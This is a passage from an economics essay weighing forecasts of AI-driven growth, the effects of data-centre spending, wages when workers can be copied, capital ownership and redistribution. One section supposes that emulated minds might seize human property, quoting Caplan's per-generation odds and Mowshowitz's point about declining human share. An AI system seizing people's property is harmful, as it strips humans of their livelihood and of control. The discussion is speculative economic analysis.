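Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, and they accept that it can lead to explosive growth in a standard textbook model. They object that such models require several conditions to hold at once. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people have to keep spending heavily on the things it makes cheap. Firms need buyers for the extra output and have to invest enough to produce it. AI also has to automate research, and it must not cause cyberattacks that destroy much of the gain.

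Past technologies spread slowly. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Korinek and colleagues allow for this in their scenarios by separating what AI can do from what firms use it for. In the extreme scenario, AI can help with or take over half of all tasks in the economy by 2030, and firms use it for 60% of those, so it affects 30% of all tasks. In the modest scenario, it can do 20% of tasks and firms use it for 20% of those, so it affects 4%. Adoption therefore accounts for slightly more of the difference between the scenarios than ability does.

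Spending matters because a product that becomes very cheap often becomes a smaller part of the economy. In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Charles Jones points out that the share of American GDP paid to computers rose to about 3.1% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to about 2%, although computers are now everywhere. Their price fell faster than their number grew. If AI makes the price of legal advice or software fall faster than their use grows, further improvements in those services will add less and less to measured growth.

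Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about how rich people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6%. If output doubled every two weeks, a tenfold rise would take less than seven weeks. This exercise shows how much richer people would be under a double-digit forecast, but it can't show that such growth is impossible. Moll and Imas have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033, a bet they could win even if Amodei's forecast came true.

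### Tasks that hold back the rest

The weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model would slow growth even if firms adopted AI immediately. In a Stanford podcast interview that McDowell (2026) wrote up, Jones compares production to a chain of 20 links. If 17 of them become infinitely strong, the chain is still only as strong as the other three. Jones's phone has about 100 million times as many transistors as a chip from the 1970s, but he guesses that it makes him perhaps twice as productive, because he still has to decide what to calculate.

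Jones and Tonetti turn this into a formula. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)),

where *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose AI takes over all the work people do at computers, which Jones and Tonetti put at about a third of GDP. With *σ* at 0.3, the value they use, output rises by less than a fifth. At 0.5 it rises by half, at 0.75 it more than triples, and at 1 there is no limit. Estimates of *σ* vary, so much of the disagreement about AI and growth comes down to this one number.

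In this calculation, the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, output would rise by nearly half even with *σ* at 0.3, which is still far less than it grew during any past mode. Automating office work alone would therefore not start a growth mode unless tasks can replace each other much more easily than Jones and Tonetti assume.

The same model predicts explosive growth if machines eventually do every task, because people then no longer limit output, and machines can make more machines and find more ideas. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth still accelerates for a long time, but it eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at those tasks. The large gains come late in either case, because growth speeds up only after automation has removed "the vast majority of the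 weak links" (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

How late growth speeds up depends on how fast machines improve. If they keep improving at the pace of the past 70 years, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In a simulation where machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people still do some tasks. But that simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so its dates look too early.

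Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) nevertheless forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author expects automation to happen sooner than Jones does. In the podcast interview, Jones said he saw no reason why AI and robots could not bring about much faster growth within 25 years, though he thought five years was probably too soon.

Research done by AI might remove the last human tasks sooner, but Korinek and colleagues find that this effect is small by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, AI's contribution to research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%, because physical work still holds research back. They call this figure a likely lower bound, since their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists criticisms from several economists who reviewed the work.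 More than one thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, while others saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment. Jones co-wrote both this model and the one with Tonetti, so their agreement about slow links is not independent support.

### The gap between years and weeks

An economy that doubled every year would grow 23 to 40 times more slowly than one with Hanson's doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The growth Amodei forecasts is more than a hundred times slower than Hanson's. If Hanson's method starts from the growth observed since 2000, it gives a doubling time of one to five months, and yearly doubling is then only about 2 to 12 times slower.

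The forecasts differ partly because they cover different dates. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080, and Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out advanced robots. Hanson's figure is for growth after the new mode has fully replaced industry, which could be a century away. In his illustration, growth passes through 8% and 14% before the economy is doubling every few weeks. Growth of 15% in 2030 could therefore be an early stage of such a transition, and 4% growth until 2040 would not rule out a later one.

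Korinek and colleagues add up the effects of AI on the tasks people do now, so their result cannot go far beyond the present economy. Hanson ignores tasks and assumes that a past ratio between the growth rates of successive modes will repeat. Explosive-growth models such as the one by Jones and Tonetti give no specific doubling time, so they cannot be used to choose between these forecasts.

That leaves real doubt about the extrapolation. Aschenbrenner and Douglas both expect extremely capable AI, but neither gives a figure close to doubling in weeks. Aschenbrenner's 30% is not meant as a maximum, since he adds "and beyond". But Davidson and Hadshar also estimated roughly yearly doubling for the first years of a fully automated economy. The forecast of doubling in weeks still depends on the historical pattern, or on production methods that nobody has developed.

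In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 AI experts and 89 people with strong forecasting records how likely world output was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median AI expert said 25%. The other group's median was 5%, which fell to 2.5% after the two groups exchanged arguments. Hanson's mode would require at least one such year, so respondents should consider its arrival by 2100 no more likely than that. However, the answers predate most of the recent progress in AI.

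In a follow-up study, 22 people who disagreed spent 20 to 80 hours each on the other side's arguments, and their forecasts still did not converge. Asterisk attributes this to weak arguments on both sides. Growth models produce explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so people rely on their initial beliefs.

### AI's effect on measured growth by late 2026

So far, AI's effect on what Americans spend money on is much clearer than its effect on what they can produce. Spending on data centres and their equipment is now about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of American GDP, according to *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026) by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser. Using a Federal Reserve model, Furman estimates that the increase in this spending since mid-2024 has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the accompanying rise in share prices,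 which encourages people to spend more, brings the total to about 0.6%.

The effect is small mainly because about three-quarters of the additional spending goes on imports, which add to other countries' output. World product includes those imports, but the additional spending is only 1.3% of American GDP, and the United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so all of the spending is about 0.3% of world product. Spread over two years, that is well within the normal variation in growth.

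By contrast, Furman had earlier calculated that American growth in the first half of 2025 would have been 0.1% at an annual rate without investment in data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). His calculation removes this investment from the total without allowing for the imports that would have disappeared too, or for the lower interest rates that would have encouraged other investment. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that the boom contributed much less to growth in 2025 after subtracting imports.

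For long-run growth, productivity matters more than construction. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Furman gave the same figure in July as the average annual rate since the end of 2019, in an interview reported by 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*. He guessed that AI had contributed about half a percentage point of the roughly 14% rise in output per hour since 2019. He expects productivity growth to settle at around 2.5% a year, up from 1.5%, and not to reach 10%.

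Other economists disagree about whether even this much is visible. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson saw a productivity take-off in revised figures that cut 2025 job growth from 584,000 to 181,000. Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in similar data. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve researchers Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the recent rise in productivity growth mostly to causes older than generative AI, and expect most of the economic transition to come later. The effect may be small partly because firms still use AI lightly. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that the gains executives perceived were larger than the measured ones.

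This is weak evidence about a later growth mode. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios barely differ before 2028, so the figures for 2026 fit all of them. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether it later explodes or falls to 0.5%. A small effect is equally consistent with AI merely keeping American growth at its existing rate, as electricity did.

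The boom in data centres is also weak evidence that a new mode has begun. It reflects what investors expect from AI, and the money comes from the rest of the economy. A new mode would need machine workers whose output paid for more machine workers, and the start of such growth could easily be too small to see in GDP figures. If a sector of this kind made up 0.1% of output and doubled every year, it would at first add only about a tenth of a percentage point to growth, which is too little to detect, but it would overtake the rest of the economy in a little over ten years.

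## Total output and income per person

Population and income per person have contributed very differently to the growth of world product in different eras. Splitting De Long's series at 1750 shows the change:

| Quantity | Growth, 5000 BC to 1750 | Doubling time | Growth, 1750 to 2000 | Doubling time | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World product | 250-fold | 850 years | 320-fold | 30 years | 28 |
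| Population | 144-fold | 940 years | 8.7-fold | 80 years | 12 |
| Income per person | 1.7-fold | 8,600 years | 37-fold | 48 years | 180 |
| Income per person, without new goods | 1.7-fold | 8,500 years | 9-fold | 78 years | 110 |

World product doubled about eight times in each period. Population growth accounted for seven of those doublings before 1750 but only three after, when rising income per person accounted for the other five. Without De Long's allowance for new goods, population and income per person contributed about equally after 1750. The early income figures are weaker evidence, because De Long inferred them from population growth.

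### Why farming produced more people instead of richer ones

The usual explanation comes from Thomas Malthus, an English economist who wrote around 1800. Suppose better crops raise a region's harvest by 10%. Families eat better and more of their children survive, so the population grows. If it grows by 0.5% a year, it will be 10% larger after about twenty years, and each person will have no more than before the harvest improved.

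This works only if population can grow as fast as output. Under farming it easily could, since output grew by less than 0.1% a year. In the late twentieth century output grew by almost 5% a year, faster than human populations grow even when families are large. Parents in richer countries also began to have fewer children.

Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, doubts that the two kinds of growth are comparable. In an interview with Epoch AI, he describes growth in the distant past as making more copies of the same object, the human body, whereas modern growth mostly brings new and better goods. He compares the two to "apples and oranges". He is discussing whether ideas have become harder to find, but the point applies equally to growth modes. If one counts people, growth became 12 times faster after 1750, and if one counts income per person, it became 180 times faster. (These averages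 include the slow start of industry, so the 28-fold figure for world product is below Hanson's.)

Total output is still reasonable to forecast, because an economy of a given size can support about as much research or use about as much energy whether it has many poor people or fewer rich ones. But that is no reason to expect a process that multiplied people and one that multiplied goods per person to speed up growth by similar factors.

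### Wages when workers can be copied

Brain emulations would remove the limit on how fast the number of workers can grow. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected emulations, which he then called "uploads", to reproduce quickly and push wages down while total wealth rose. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he says emulations would become so numerous that wages would fall close to subsistence.

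For an em, subsistence means the cost of its hardware, energy and cooling. If an em earns $20 an hour and costs $5 an hour to run, whoever makes another copy can gain up to $15 an hour. Competition among the copies lowers the wage, and copying remains profitable until the wage is close to $5. If hardware then becomes cheaper, the wage falls further.

How far wages would stay above subsistence matters a great deal to the ems. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of Hanson's book, raises the question of whether the margin would be 50% or 1%. A reply on the same page gives 10% as a guess at the typical margin. The review adds that even with wages near subsistence, ems would be richer than people today by some measures.

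Bill Woolsey, a commenter on Econlib (2016), questions the comparison with Malthus. He argues that human populations grew because people wanted sex and families, but nobody has an obvious reason to want as many ems as possible. Profit could be the reason, since each copy that earns more than it costs benefits its owner or itself. This explains why wages would fall, but not who would ultimately want everything the ems produce.

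The table shows a simple case in which output and the number of ems both double every month. It starts with one billion ems, each producing $12,000 a year, and eight billion humans. It leaves out what the humans produce and gives output at an annual rate.

| Time | Ems | Total output | Output per em | Output per human | 1% of output, shared equally among humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 billion | $12 trillion | $12,000 | $1,500 | $15 |
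| 6 months | 64 billion | $770 trillion | $12,000 | $96,000 | $960 |
| 10 months | 1 trillion | $12,300 trillion | $12,000 | $1.5 million | $15,000 |
| 12 months | 4.1 trillion | $49,000 trillion | $12,000 | $6.1 million | $61,000 |

Output per em stays the same, as output per farmer nearly did. Output per human rises 4,096-fold, but most of it would go to running the ems and building more, so humans could not spend it. Hanson makes this point in a comment on Econlib (2016), saying that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist. For ems, that means things like computers, energy and cooling.

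This growth might not seem fast to the ems. An em running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience about 83 years between doublings.

### Whether people could still live on wages

In Hanson's growth model, human wages first rise as computers make people more productive. Once machines take over enough jobs, wages fall as fast as computer prices. If those prices halve every two years, a $40,000 wage falls to $1,250 in ten years. The essay in IEEE Spectrum allows an exception for jobs where rich customers insist on a human, but concludes that if machines took over every task, most people could not live on their wages.

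Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less bleak result. In this model, AI can do any job given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. A worker's wage settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. That value does not fall to zero, because the computing power could be producing something else. Total wages also never fall below their level before AI. If they did, a group of workers could produce more by cutting themselves off and working in the old way.

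Wages would nevertheless become a negligible part of the economy. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. On these figures, eight billion brains have 80,000 to 8 million times as much computing power as the computers. The computers would catch up after their total computing power doubled 16 to 23 times. Ten doublings later, labour's share of income would be at most about 0.1%, even if no wage had fallen.

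The guarantee applies only to total wages. If scarce compute limits automation, machines take over tasks gradually and wages adjust smoothly. If a lack of AI methods limits it, a group of workers' wages can drop suddenly when a new method can do the last task that only they could do.

Restrepo's argument also requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. A group working in the old way would also need land and energy, and would have to compete with the machine economy for them. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that if some essential input cannot expand quickly, wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. Suppose a quarter of all income goes to landowners and the supply of land is fixed. If the number of workers, including machines, doubles twelve times and nothing else changes, output rises 512-fold but the wage falls to one-eighth.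 A household that earned $30,000 from work and $10,000 from land would then get $3,750 from work and $5.1 million from land, while a household with the same wages but no land would get only the $3,750.

Restrepo replies that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, wages and income from other scarce inputs would together be at least as high as before. That is true in the example too, but it only helps people who own land or receive a share of the rent. Restrepo's reassurance about wages is therefore weakest in an economy that doubles many times on a fixed amount of land.

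### Who would own the machines

Hanson expects people to live on capital. In IEEE Spectrum, he argues that the wealth of those who own land or machine businesses would grow about as fast as the economy, and that "any small part of this wealth" would let humans live comfortably. The worked example supports this for the average person, since one per cent of output is worth only $15 a year per person at the start but $15,000 after ten months. If the economy doubled yearly instead, reaching $15,000 would take ten years. Faster growth would therefore shorten the time between people losing their wages and being able to live on a small share of output.

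Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, thinks *The Age of Em* undersells this prospect. Hanson calls humans "marginalized" in the em era, but Caplan argues in his Econlib review that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginal if they owned 90% of today's financial assets and housing. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan sums up Hanson's forecast as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who thought that population growth makes people richer. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan’s Case For Socialism* replies that this means plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, which is where Karl Marx thought capitalism was heading.

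The objection is a good one, because many people own almost nothing. Trammell and Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. Poorer households with some wealth hold much of it in their homes, and a cheap house contributes little to a machine economy. American income before redistribution has a Gini coefficient of 0.42, where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has all of it. Trammell and Patel think this could rise to a level such as 0.95 under full automation. The highest recorded figure for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

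If machines can fully replace workers, inequality could keep growing. Today, when rich people save more, each additional machine earns less and wages rise, which limits the gap. Full replacement would remove that limit. Rich investors also have access to private companies that most savers cannot buy into. With very fast growth, differences in returns would quickly lead to large differences in wealth. If one fortune doubled every month and another every two months, the ratio of the first to the second would grow 64-fold in a year. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to make their workers more productive with modern equipment.

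Nothing like this has shown up in the data yet. The economist William Nordhaus has suggested that the share of income going to owners of capital should rise as full automation approaches. Trammell told Epoch AI that he had updated Nordhaus's figures and found them still flat. But this sign could come late if AI advances in laboratories before it reaches the rest of the economy.

### Whether human property would be safe

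Owning a small share is only useful if the owner can keep it. Hanson's book calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans would become like today's retirees, whom workers do not rob, partly because everyone depends on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan replies that ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each em generation had an independent 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over a year of about a hundred generations would be about 40%. At 0.01% per generation, it would be only 1%, so the yearly risk depends almost entirely on the chance per generation, which nobody knows. In the later exchange on Econlib, Hanson says he can offer few guarantees and can say little about what would follow the year or two that the book covers.

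Caplan does not expect a revolt. He argues that most ems would in effect be slaves with little human personality, because the law would not treat them as human and the people copying brains would choose docile ones (Caplan 2016). In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson reports finding no support for this in research on slavery. Their disagreement matters greatly for the ems' lives but less for human income, because competition would leave a free em with little more than a slave's upkeep. Either way, most of the surplus would go to whoever owned the hardware and land.

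Free ems could save, however, and might gradually come to own more than humans. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel implicitly assume that humans will keep holding the capital and that others will respect their claims indefinitely. If human owners spent a tenth of their returns while everyone else reinvested everything, then after ten doublings of the economy, about as many as in a past growth mode, the humans' wealth would have grown about 500-fold, but their share would have halved, leaving them with less power to protect what they owned.

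### Redistribution

Governments could give a share to people who own nothing. Hanson suggested in 1994 that societies would do better to accept uploads, "or at worst" tax them, than to delay or segregate them. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing the returns. Trammell and Patel favour a highly progressive global tax on capital. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare the main proposals and warn that people who entered the transition with little saved could not support themselves without such measures.

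Existing taxes would not be enough. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect taxes on wages to become irrelevant once labour income disappears, leaving consumption taxes as the main source of revenue. In a later stage, when the economy centres on AI, they expect consumption taxes to fail too, leaving taxes on capital. The speed of growth would also be a problem. At the pace in the example, output would double twelve times between one annual budget and the next.

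Whether governments would want to share the gains is less certain than whether they could afford to. Astral Codex Ten suggests that in a rich enough world, even a tiny amount of redistribution plus private charity might let the poor "live like kings". But it also points out that cheap AI labour removes a major reason for states to serve their citizens, which is the need for skilled workers. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* raises the same concern about relying on a basic income. Hanson's arithmetic is persuasive that a small share would be enough, but it does not show that people without property would get one.

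### Machines that are not people

An AI that is not a person has no living standard, so income per person would mean income per human. GDP would also depend on whether AIs count as people. Suppose a machine worker produces $12,000 a year, of which $9,000 pays for its electricity, cooling and repairs and $3,000 goes into new equipment. If it counts as a person, the $9,000 is consumption and GDP includes all $12,000. If it is a company's software, the $9,000 is a business expense, which GDP leaves out to avoid counting it twice, so GDP includes only $3,000. The level of GDP differs by a factor of four, but the growth rate is the same in both cases.

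Demand would also depend on whether the machines are consumers. Ems would be a growing group of customers for hardware and energy. If machines are not consumers, all final output has to go to human consumption, governments or investment. People could not double their consumption of familiar goods every month for long, so nearly all output would soon consist of machines for making machines. Woolsey compares this to Marx's account of capital goods producing ever more capital goods, and doubts that a market economy works that way.

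Demand might still keep growing. Trammell mentions military competition between countries and new products that people want much more than existing ones, such as pills that prevent death. Restrepo lists projects such as fusion energy and defence against asteroids. These are plausible reasons for a much larger economy, but none obviously requires one that doubles every few weeks.

Trammell has also looked for goods that machines already make without human help. He traces each dollar spent on a product back through its suppliers to find how much ultimately pays for capital and how much for labour. If labour's share reached zero, production could continue without any people. For semiconductors, the split has long been about half and half.

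### What GDP would measure

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. Goods that become very abundant usually lose weight in this average, as computers did. If goods that double every month make up 5% of spending and everything else grows by 3% a year, measured output doubles in about 19 months, compared with about six years if those goods make up 1%.

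Trammell thinks shifts in spending toward new goods could keep measured growth modest for a while even after machines do all the work. New goods start with a small share of spending, gain a large one as they become affordable, and lose it once everyone has plenty. At any time, most spending might therefore be on goods that the economy is only moderately good at making. He does not expect this to hold growth near its present rate forever, and thinks growth will more likely than not reach ten times today's rate within 50 years.

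Some economists already see a gap of this kind. According to Import AI, researchers from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada put the output of the American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025. They estimate that its quality-adjusted output was growing by roughly 2,600% a year, and they find that little of this growth shows up in GDP. That rate implies a doubling time of about two and a half months, which is within the range that Hanson's method gives for a new mode. But the sector is less than 1% of the American economy, and the estimate depends heavily on how one values improvements in AI.

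The same difficulty affects comparisons between eras. Trammell imagines an economy whose only product is horses. Doubling the number of horses doubles its GDP, so with enough horses its GDP exceeds that of any modern country. Yet no number of horses would make its people as well off as a middle-class American. Topher Hallquist, a commenter on Econlib, imagines that income per person, measured in basic food, rises eightfold by 2116, or about 2% a year. If personal assistants also become free and a robot butler costs as much as a washing machine, it is unclear whether eightfold is the right figure.

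Real GDP can depend on the order of events. Trammell describes two histories that begin and end with identical economies but have the microwave and the iPhone invented at different times. The usual way of linking one year's GDP to the next can give these histories different total growth, unless everyone has the same unchanging tastes and spends the same share of income on each good whether rich or poor. A forecast of a two-week doubling time is therefore imprecise unless it specifies what doubles.

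Counting workers would largely avoid these problems in an em economy. If ems did the same work at the end of the year as at the start, doubling their number would double output, much as doubling the number of farmers once did. Growth would be harder to measure in an economy of AI systems that kept improving and inventing new products, and physical quantities such as energy use would track it more reliably than GDP.
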